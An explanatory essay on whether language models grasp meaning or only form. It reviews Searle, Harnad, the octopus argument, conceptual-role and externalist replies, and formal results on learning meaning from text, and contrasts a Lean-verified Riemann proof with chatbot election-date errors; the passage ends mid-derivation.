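# The syntax-semantics gap in language models: why fluent output can be verified in some domains and not in others

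## Syntax, semantics and external checks

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. Its sentences are almost always grammatical and usually relevant. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether such a program handles only the form of language or also its meaning, and the distance between the two is called the "syntax-semantics gap". The disagreement matters in practice because fluent text can be false, and readers cannot tell whether it is from the fluency alone. In some fields a machine can catch false statements before anyone relies on them, but in others people have to check the text themselves and may not do so.

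Examples of both came in autumn 2026. On November 20, two months after OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof over months of work with Anthropic's language model Claude, and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) stressed that this work depended heavily on his guidance. The proof came without a paper and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language and program for writing mathematical proofs and checking them by machine. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.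 A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

The chatbots that Americans consulted before the November 3 midterm elections run on the same kind of program, and they got much easier questions wrong. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, so anyone who believed it would have turned up a day late. Most chatbot answers sound confident and authoritative (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so users may not check them.

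The difference came from external checks rather than difficulty, since the date of an election is an easier problem than the Riemann hypothesis. Several independent proof-checking programs checked the mathematical output before it reached the reader, whereas readers had to look up the election date themselves.

### Form and meaning in ordinary language

Syntax is the symbols of a language and the rules for arranging them, regardless of what they stand for. Semantics is meaning, which covers what expressions stand for and the conditions under which statements are true. A sentence can follow the rules of syntax and still be meaningless or false. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but makes no sense. Muse Spark made a more common kind of error, a sentence that makes sense but is false. "Election Day is November 4, 2026" is wrong by one character,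 since the correct date is November 3, and both versions are grammatical. Choosing the correct one requires knowing that "Election Day" means the Tuesday after the first Monday in November under American federal law, and then checking a calendar.

Philosophers use the word "grounding" for a connection between symbols and the things they refer to that does not run only through other symbols. A person who tried to learn Hungarian from a Hungarian dictionary alone could only connect words to other words, whereas a child who hears the word "ballot" while a parent fills one in can connect the word to the object. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position as the person with the dictionary, although some researchers argue that text contains more information about the world than this comparison suggests. Many current systems also take in more than text. *Agentic Large Language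 Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses the term "language model" broadly enough to include systems that process images and issue commands to software tools, which have at least some contact with things other than words.

Grounding is a property of the model, whereas an external standard is something outside the model that determines whether an output is right, such as a rule system, a record, an experiment or an agreed expert judgement. For example, the federal statute and the calendar together determine the date of an election, so a proposed date can be checked against them whether it came from a lifelong voter, a language model or a random number generator.

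### How a check of form can guarantee truth

Logicians distinguish precisely between form and meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both. The deductive system specifies which inferences are correct, and the semantics gives the conditions under which sentences are true.

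A deductive system can be very simple. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof. A proof is a sequence of formulas A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier formulas, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last formula is the one the proof establishes. The definition does not refer to truth, and someone who knew no mathematics could apply it by comparing the shapes of symbols on paper.

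In logic, a formula is true or false relative to a model, which fixes what the symbols stand for. This sense of "model" is unrelated to "language model". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a sentence X follows from a set of sentences K when every model that makes all of K true also makes X true. There are usually infinitely many models, so nobody can establish this by checking every one.

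Soundness removes the need to. A rule system is sound if whatever it derives from true premises is true; in a sound system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Three lines are enough to show how this works:

1. P ⇒ Q (premise)
2. P (premise)
3. Q (from lines 1 and 2)

To check line 3, a program looks for an earlier line that consists of some formula, an arrow and then Q, and for another earlier line that repeats the formula before the arrow. It finds both and accepts line 3, without needing any information about what P and Q stand for. The step is guaranteed by the meaning of the arrow, since "P ⇒ Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If line 1 (P ⇒ Q) and line 2 (P) are both true, Q must therefore be true under every interpretation of P and Q. Each new line in a longer proof is likewise true if the lines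 it rests on are true, so the guarantee holds whether the proof has three lines or 17 million.

A valid derivation guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Let P be "the first Monday of November 2026 is the 2nd" and Q be "Election Day is November 3". Both premises are true, and so is the conclusion. Now let P be "the first Monday of November 2026 is the 3rd" and Q be "Election Day is November 4". Line 1 is still true, because Election Day is the day after the first Monday. But line 2 is false, because November 3 is a Tuesday, so the derivation produces Muse Spark's wrong date even though every step is valid. The program correctly accepts both derivations. Finding the false premise requires checking a calendar, because the three lines don't show which day of the week November 3 is.

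A mechanical check also needs rules that preserve truth. A program could apply the invalid rule "from P ⇒ Q and Q, infer P" as easily as a valid one. From "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it would infer "it rained", even if someone had hosed the street down on a dry day. Somebody has to show that the rules preserve truth, and logicians do not entirely agree on which rules do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* points out that the correctness of a deductive system depends on which principles of inference are valid, and that classical, intuitionistic and relevance logic give rival answers. Most mathematicians work within classical logic, so the dispute has little bearing on their work.

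The Riemann proof has all of these pieces. Mathematicians do not publish proofs in Hilbert's form, as Nesterov observes, but a proof in Lean must be comparably strict. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are the premises. Several independently written checkers then accepted the steps. According to the Lean community blog, two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof. This soundness result applies to the checking programs themselves and assumes set theory.

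The remaining question of meaning was whether the formal sentence that the code proves is really the Riemann hypothesis. Software could show only that the sentence matched one already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how that sentence was added to Mathlib. In ordinary notation, the sentence states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at the negative even integers, has real part ½. Only people who understand both the formal sentence and Riemann's conjecture can judge whether they match, and experts in Lean and in number theory had already done so.

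### How a language model learns

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant, so further training follows. Human raters compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable.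 For tasks where a program can judge the result, such as calculations with known answers or code that has to pass tests, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the kind that the program accepts more probable. Developers call the program's automatic judgement a verifiable reward.

The penalty in pretraining depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the next token in the text. Many texts from 2025 give Election Day as November 4, which was correct that year. A model that makes such sentences probable gets a low penalty, whether or not the date is right for 2026. Muse Spark's mistake may have begun this way, but this is a guess. Truth does affect the penalty indirectly, because people write more true sentences about election dates than false ones, and a model that has learned the facts predicts such texts better. Likely text is therefore often true. Human ratings help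 a little more, because raters mark down the errors they notice. But the ratings reward approval, and a rater in a hurry may approve a wrong date in a well-written answer. Automatic checks come closest to rewarding correctness itself, but they are available only where someone can build a checker.

### Three claims

It is tempting to go straight from the thought that models deal only in form to the conclusion that their output needs checking from outside. That step runs three claims together:

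1. Language models lack meaning.
2. This lack is what causes their confident errors.
3. External checks make up for the lack where such checks exist.

Any one of these could be true while another is false. They also need different kinds of evidence, so the tests below are separate.

The claim that language models lack meaning is about what goes on inside them and what they have contact with. Philosophers have argued for it with thought experiments such as John Searle's Chinese Room, and researchers can now also look for traces of meaning in a model's internal activity. Accuracy alone does not settle the question, because a model might give the right date for an election without grasping what an election is, and a person who knows what an election is can confidently misremember the date.

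If people who understand a subject can still be confidently wrong, a lack of understanding may not explain why models are. The cause may instead be training, which favors likely text and answers that raters approve of, and would presumably do so whether or not the model understood anything. To test whether missing meaning causes the errors, researchers could look for errors that disappear when a model acquires the relevant meaning but its training incentives stay the same, though this experiment would be difficult.

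External checks have a good record so far, at least in mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. The record is short, and Aaronson also recalled that past bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs, had let through proofs of 0 = 1. The checkers made the Riemann proof trustworthy, but they did not give anyone an understanding of it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its million-dollar prize for a solution until mathematicians understand the argument, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute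 says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

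## The argument that language models have form without meaning

In 1980, a philosopher argued that programs following handwritten rules lack understanding, and in 2020 two linguists adapted the argument to neural networks that learn from text. Over that period, critics said machines lacked first understanding, then a link between symbols and objects, and most recently a link between sentences and what speakers intend by them. Some replies address only one of these versions.

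### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) criticized a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. If a customer in a story was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though the story didn't say so. Supporters claimed that the program literally understood the story.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a rule book in English. The rules told him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the writing consisted of a story and questions about it, and with good enough rules his answers would match a native speaker's. He would still not understand a word of Chinese. The argument runs as follows:

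1. A computer program manipulates symbols purely by their shapes.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand and understand nothing of what the symbols mean.
3. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room already gives perfect answers, so no improvement in a machine's answers could count against it. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he thought that brains understand because of their particular biology, which a program does not reproduce.

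Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system does not either, since it is now only a part of him. This inference is questionable, because the man might lack an understanding that some process inside him has, just as a company can lose money while one of its divisions makes a profit. Searle replied that the Chinese process would know only which squiggles come after which, but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute. He accused his critics of assuming what they had to prove, and the charge seems to apply to both sides.

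Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer into a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle noted that this "robot reply" concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He added that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he cannot read, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. If he is right, the image input of current models makes no difference, because images reach the network as numbers, just as text does. The 2025 paper interprets the room more constructively, as setting the task of explaining how a whole system could understand Chinese when the component that manipulates its symbols does not.

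### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol manipulation but thought that sensors could help. He asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own. He thought the symbols in a conventional program, like the words in a book, have only the meaning that human readers give them.

Harnad's illustration is again a single-language dictionary, this time in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language would find it difficult, but perhaps not impossible, to learn Chinese from it alone. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Someone with no language at all could not learn Chinese this way, because each definition would lead only to more symbols. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

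His remedy was to build meaning up from the senses. A system would first form copies of what its sensors receive, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from other animals, and "horse" would become the name for whatever sets off that detector. Once some words were connected to the world in this way, most others could be learned from descriptions alone. A system that can pick out horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from the sentence "a zebra is a striped horse".

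A model that learns only from text has no such starting stock. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still considers this a shortcoming of ChatGPT, although he admits that its abilities surprised him. He guesses that constraints in language itself, which emerge only in enormous quantities of text, partly make up for this lack.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the argument to language models such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI system. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "language model" strictly, for a system trained only to predict strings of text. They define meaning as a relation

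M ⊆ E × I

in which E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes that speakers pursue by saying things. M therefore consists of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the intent may be to have someone close the window. Bender and Koller distinguish this from the sentence's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context and in this case is simply that the temperature is low. Conventional meaning also reaches beyond language, since one can compare it with the world and find it true or false.

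With these definitions, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the octopus thought experiment is meant to support. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

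O handles small talk well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" in similar exchanges, so O sends that and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and O cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller make the same argument about a model trained only on the text of Java programs, and researchers have since examined that argument with formal proofs.

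In the catapult exchange, A is the one who makes sense of the reply. People who write English usually mean something by it, so A assumes that O does too. Grindrod recalls an older philosophical example of words without a speaker. If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace a sentence about Nero, the ant has not said anything about him.

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors gave the idea its most famous name when they called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means that probabilities govern the choice of words. The charge, as Rhee (2026) summarises it in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is that a model can produce fluent text by recombining linguistic forms in ways that may have no connection to meaning. A frequent retort is that people are stochastic parrots too. Bender (2024) calls this dehumanising and observes that those who say it surely perceive their own agency. That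 may be so, but her reply does not identify what people have that models lack.

Bender and Koller (2020) give a better answer, drawn from research on how children learn. In experiments they cite, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Children evidently need more than exposure to words, but this doesn't show that every learner does, and no child has been exposed to nearly as much text as a language model.

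### Meaning as a role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning must relate words to something outside language. "Justice" does not refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" could not, yet both are meaningful. People also used "morning star" and "evening star" for a long time without knowing that both refer to Venus.

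Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or replace them with electronic tags inside the envelope. Very roughly, something is a stamp because a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its links with "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call this a conceptual-role or inferential-role theory of meaning. Text is full of such links because the people who wrote it have concepts linked in this way. They compare learning these links from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

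They conclude that the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. People who did not yet know that water is H₂O similarly lacked part of the meaning of "water", but we would still say the word meant something to them.

Bender and Koller had anticipated this kind of reply. To them, a web of relations among expressions is only a deeper sort of syntax, which leaves out the purpose of language, conveying intents. Harnad's dictionary example raises the same problem, since "payment" and "letter" are themselves defined by other words. Piantadosi and Hill do not deny that reference matters for some concepts, but they treat it as one optional part of a word's role, alongside things like color, which makes meaning a matter of degree.

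How much meaning language models lack is partly an empirical question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word representations from language models precisely onto representations from vision models, and so find the right visual concept from text alone. This result favors Piantadosi and Hill. An octopus with such word representations might need only a few labelled pictures to recognise a coconut.

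### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen dispute Premise 2, that the training data contain only expressions. They belong to the externalist tradition in philosophy, which holds that what a word refers to depends on its history and not on what the speaker knows or can do. A student who has only heard that Peano was some mathematician can still ask a question about Peano, because other people's use of the name connects it to him. The strings in a model's training data have histories of this kind, unlike the ant's track in the sand. A model that learned "Peano" from them could therefore refer to Peano, as the student does.

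In a 2025 paper that Rhee summarises, Koch draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke to develop this idea for proper names and some related terms. Koch argues that a language model's texts can refer successfully because a chain of use from the training data to the output sustains the reference.

A word's history cannot be enough on its own to give it reference, because a real parrot also picks up its words from people. If a parrot squawks "Nero", the name's history leads back to the emperor, yet few would say that the parrot is talking about him. Kripke himself required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same person as before, and whether a language model can have such an intention is close to Bender and Koller's original question. Rhee raises the related objection that a chain of use does not explain how the inherited reference guides anything the model does.

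### Grounding for vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for the missing link inside the model. A language model does not compute with symbols of the kind Harnad had in mind. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves tokens that occur in similar contexts close together. The question is what could connect these vectors to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière find that the literature uses "grounding" for five different things, which Rhee explains roughly as follows:

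- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the coordination of understanding between partners in a conversation.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored knowledge.

They regard referential grounding as the core of the problem and, according to Rhee, set two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about something through a causal link, and a process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. A heart, for example, both pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump blood because only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived.

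Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. Training on human ratings also tends to reward true answers, since raters generally prefer them, so it may preserve an internal state because that state tracks the facts. This is roughly why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider models trained on human feedback good candidates for referential grounding. They also conclude that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such grounding, but they do not claim that these models understand anything.

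Raters sometimes approve false answers, which weakens the argument. The states that survive training may then have the function of tracking what raters like, which only partly overlaps with the truth. The argument would be stronger for models trained against an automatic checker, at least in subjects where checkers exist.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the critics' most developed answer to all talk of inherited grounding. They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On one route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable texts, and let P_AI(h) be the set that the model's answer conveys. The model does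 well when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that everything it conveys is something the careful reader could have concluded. Their name for any other case is "hallucination", which covers unsupported claims even when they happen to be true. People also have a direct route to the world through experience, and the model's side of the diagram has no counterpart to it. A model gives the right date for an election because people who knew the date wrote it down. Floridi and his co-authors conclude that models do not solve the symbol grounding problem and instead circumvent it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded.

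Floridi and his co-authors seem to agree with Mandelkern and Linzen on the facts. Both accept that a model's words are connected to the world through human use. Mandelkern and Linzen, as externalists, count this connection as reference, as they would for the student who uses Peano's name, whereas Floridi and his co-authors count it as borrowing. But the student has seen people, chalk and blackboards, and can relate Peano to them, while a model trained only on text depends on human use for every connection between its words and the world.

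### One understanding or several

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that the critics treat "understanding" as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. In their example, a person might show understanding of the word "door" by using it correctly in sentences or by pointing at a door. If someone carrying a heavy box calls out "door!", a bystander who replies "yes, it is" knows what a door is but has missed the request to open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson therefore separate structural understanding, which produces coherent language and is the aim of language models, from the abilities to identify things, interpret other people's intentions and carry out instructions.

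Bender and Koller's definition mainly concerns other people's intentions. Sahlgren and Carlsson derive from it the odd result that a scripted chatbot for booking restaurant tables would understand language more fully than a model that nearly matches people at reading comprehension, because the chatbot sorts its customers' replies into a few intents.

Searle dismissed this type of objection in advance. He agreed that understanding has kinds and degrees, but said that clear cases were all he needed: he understood English, he did not understand Chinese, and his car understood nothing. This answer works for the car, but it does not help much with language models, because people now disagree about whether they are also a clear case. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word "understanding" and treats word meaning, grounding and communicative intention as separate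 problems, which seems safer.

### What the octopus test predicted

The octopus argument includes a prediction and a conceptual claim. The prediction is that the responses of a system trained only on form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, when a new request depends on facts about the world. The conceptual claim is that such a system has not learned meaning, whatever it writes.

Bender and Koller illustrated the prediction with GPT-2. When they told it that a bear was chasing them and that they had only sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt led to five longer answers, one of which was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven and six. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

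Sahlgren and Carlsson predicted the opposite a year later. They agreed that an octopus with access only to A and B's messages would fail, but asked about one that had tapped the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. It would have come across a great deal about bears and sticks, and might well send something useful, although it still could not recognise a bear. They were right, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. On arithmetic, Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites experiments in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to add whole numbers. Those networks learned only by predicting the next token, so they meet Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

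The bear might seem too easy a test, since the internet is full of advice about bears. Bender and Koller considered whether O could keep responding convincingly without understanding meaning, and replied that it would have to memorise infinitely many responses, because people constantly have new things to say. Memorisation cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped Alpöge to find and that the Lean community certified in November 2026, because no existing text contained it.

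Strictly, the prediction covers only systems trained on string prediction, and Claude has had further training. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training data contain more than bare text, such as labels showing that one sentence follows from another. They also allowed that software tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warned that the argument supports no strong prediction about models with additional kinds of training. A defender can therefore say that the prediction was never about Claude. But then it isn't about the chatbots people use either, since they have had such training too, and this defence doesn't save the claim about arithmetic.

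The failures that remain do little to support the argument that language models have form without meaning. Muse Spark got an election date wrong in answer to a routine question, but people also make mistakes on such questions. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, add that a system might understand language and still fail the octopus test, since even humans can fail it. Many fluent English speakers, for example, could not explain how to fight off a bear with sticks. Passing a behavioral test does not prove understanding either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that such tests always have gaps that an unsophisticated model could slip through.

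None of this refutes the conceptual claim, and a remark about translation in the 2020 paper shows why. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller conceded that if such systems became as accurate as conventional ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. The same reply can be made about bear advice, sums and the Riemann hypothesis. It is a legitimate reply, and Searle relied on it from the beginning, but a claim that is compatible with every possible output can't be used to predict which outputs a model will produce. People who cite the claim as a reason why models will fail at some task are making the prediction again.

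### Definitions and evidence

Several of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts about language models. Whether inherited reference is real reference depends on what one requires of reference, and whether relations among words amount to meaning depends on how much importance one gives to the objects those words refer to. Searle's room is the extreme case because he stipulated that its answers were perfect.

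Premise 3 of the octopus argument is different because it concerns how much of the relation between words and the world a learner can recover from text, which is a question for mathematics and experiment. The answer could be none, some, or all of it.

If understanding means recovering the intent behind an expression, as Bender and Koller define it, researchers can look for that intent inside the model. Bender says in lecture slides that a language model used as a chatbot cannot recognise communicative intent. Yet *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a user intends more reliably than they act on it. Bender could reply that recognising an intent takes more than representing it, since her slides describe conversation as a joint activity in which both partners build the meaning. The experiment would then not settle the matter, because the disagreement would be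 about the definition of understanding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal may be easier to test. Researchers could compare a model before and after training on human ratings, using questions on which raters tend to approve a false answer. If training strengthens internal states that match what raters approve rather than the facts, the case for grounding through human feedback becomes much weaker.

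## How much meaning text alone can reveal

The third premise of the octopus argument was that expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to recover what they mean. Bender and Koller also applied this premise to programming languages, where they could state it more exactly by defining a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagined a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. If someone then asked the model to run a program, it would have no basis for doing so, because its training data never showed what running a program does.

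But programmers also write assertions into their code, such as

x = 3; assert x == 3

The first part gives x the value 3, and the second stops the program with an error if x is anything else. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a learner that saw many such lines might work out that "=" assigns a value. Ordinary sentences can provide similar clues. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions, and people are more likely to write it when it is true. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether an unlimited supply of such clues would be enough.

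### Working out which expressions are equal

They start with the denotation of an expression e in a context κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧. The context is the text on either side of the expression, and the denotation is the expression's value in that context. In the program "x = 2; x + 6", for example, the denotation of "x + 6" is 8.

A language is strongly transparent if each expression denotes the same thing in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers form such a language, since "2+6" denotes 8 in any longer sum. Python is not strongly transparent, because the variable x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another.

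The assertion oracle is an idealised source of assertions. Given any two expressions and a context, it returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

A learner can query the oracle about any pair, whereas real code contains only the assertions that people happened to write. A learner that fails with the oracle would therefore also fail with ordinary assertions.

Merrill and his co-authors then define understanding as "emulation", which takes two programs. The first, the emulator, can query the oracle and turns each expression into a representation, much as a language model turns text into internal numbers. The second, the comparator, cannot query the oracle. It takes two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same denotation. A class of languages can be emulated if a single pair of programs always gets this right for every language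 in the class.

Their first theorem is that strongly transparent languages can be emulated, and they prove it with a procedure. To represent "2+6", the emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks with the oracle whether each one equals "2+6" until it finds a match. If the list begins 0, 1, 2 and so on, the first match is "8", in ninth place, so the emulator outputs 9. It also outputs 9 for "5+3", and the comparator only has to check that the two numbers are the same. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. Strong transparency ensures that expressions that are equal on their own are equal in every context. The procedure would be far too slow for long expressions, but it shows that equality of meaning can in principle be learned from assertions.

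Bender and Koller could object that whoever built the emulator also built in what the oracle's answers mean. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, removed this help. They trained a small model of the GPT-2 type on 819 million lines such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

where T and F stand for true and false, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The model received these lines as bare text, with no information about what "=" or any other symbol meant, and no line directly equated a formula with T or F. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity, to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% when they applied the same method to an untrained model. The training text had to include lines of the form a = a, however, and without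 them accuracy fell to chance.

When Wu and colleagues changed the rules so that a negation could alter the value of symbols elsewhere in the formula, the language was no longer strongly transparent and accuracy fell to 79.9%. English is not strongly transparent either. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. The first theorem therefore does not cover English, but English may still be possible to emulate, because some languages that are not strongly transparent can be emulated. GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, did no better than chance at identifying where swapping two expressions for the same thing changes a sentence's meaning, but both models are now very old.

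### The hidden constant

Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of languages for which emulation fails. The programs in them look like this:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

In each program, leq() tests whether a number, such as 5, is less than M. The number varies from program to program. M is constant within a language, but no program states its value, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to decide whether leq() has the same value as True in a given program.

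Suppose M is infinite. Whenever the emulator queries whether leq() equals True, the oracle returns 1. The emulator must eventually stop and output its representations. Suppose the largest number in its queries was 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the oracle would have given the same answers, so the emulator would have output the same representations. The comparator is then given a program with the number 5,000. The correct answer is "equal" if M is infinite and "not equal" if M is 1,001, but the comparator receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. More queries would not help, because the same argument applies with larger numbers.

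The proof works only if M might be infinite. If M were certain to be finite, the emulator could find it by querying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the oracle returned 0. If no program contained a number of a million or more, about 20 queries would be enough, because each could halve the remaining possibilities. The theorem also requires the emulator to make no mistakes, but one that had checked every number up to 1,000 would handle most everyday programs correctly.

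A more serious problem is that the theorem does not distinguish between learning from text and learning by experience. Running one of these programs prints True or False, which is the same information a query to the oracle gives. An experienced Python programmer who could run as many of the programs as she liked, but could not look up M, would therefore face the same limit. Merrill and his co-authors regard the result as a limit on ungrounded systems, but it seems to apply to anyone who has to identify an infinite rule from a finite number of examples.

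A variant in their appendix may matter more for text from the internet. In it, many authors with different beliefs contribute to a corpus, and the oracle returns 1 if any of them would equate the two expressions. Authors writing in 2025 and 2026, for example, would equate Election Day with different dates. With this oracle, even infinitely many queries may not determine which expressions really agree. Real text gives a learner information that this oracle leaves out, such as dates and the number of authors who make each claim.

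### Entailment from probabilities

People choose what to write next partly based on what they have already told the reader, so the probabilities of texts may contain clues to meaning beyond those in assertions. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies whether these clues reveal entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

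They begin with writers who choose at random among the things they believe to be true. Imagine equal numbers of people with no cats, one cat and two cats. At each step, a person with two cats can write "I have two cats", write "I have a cat" or stop. A person with one cat can only write "I have a cat" or stop, and a person with none can only stop. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, then x entails y exactly when

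p(xy) = p(xx).

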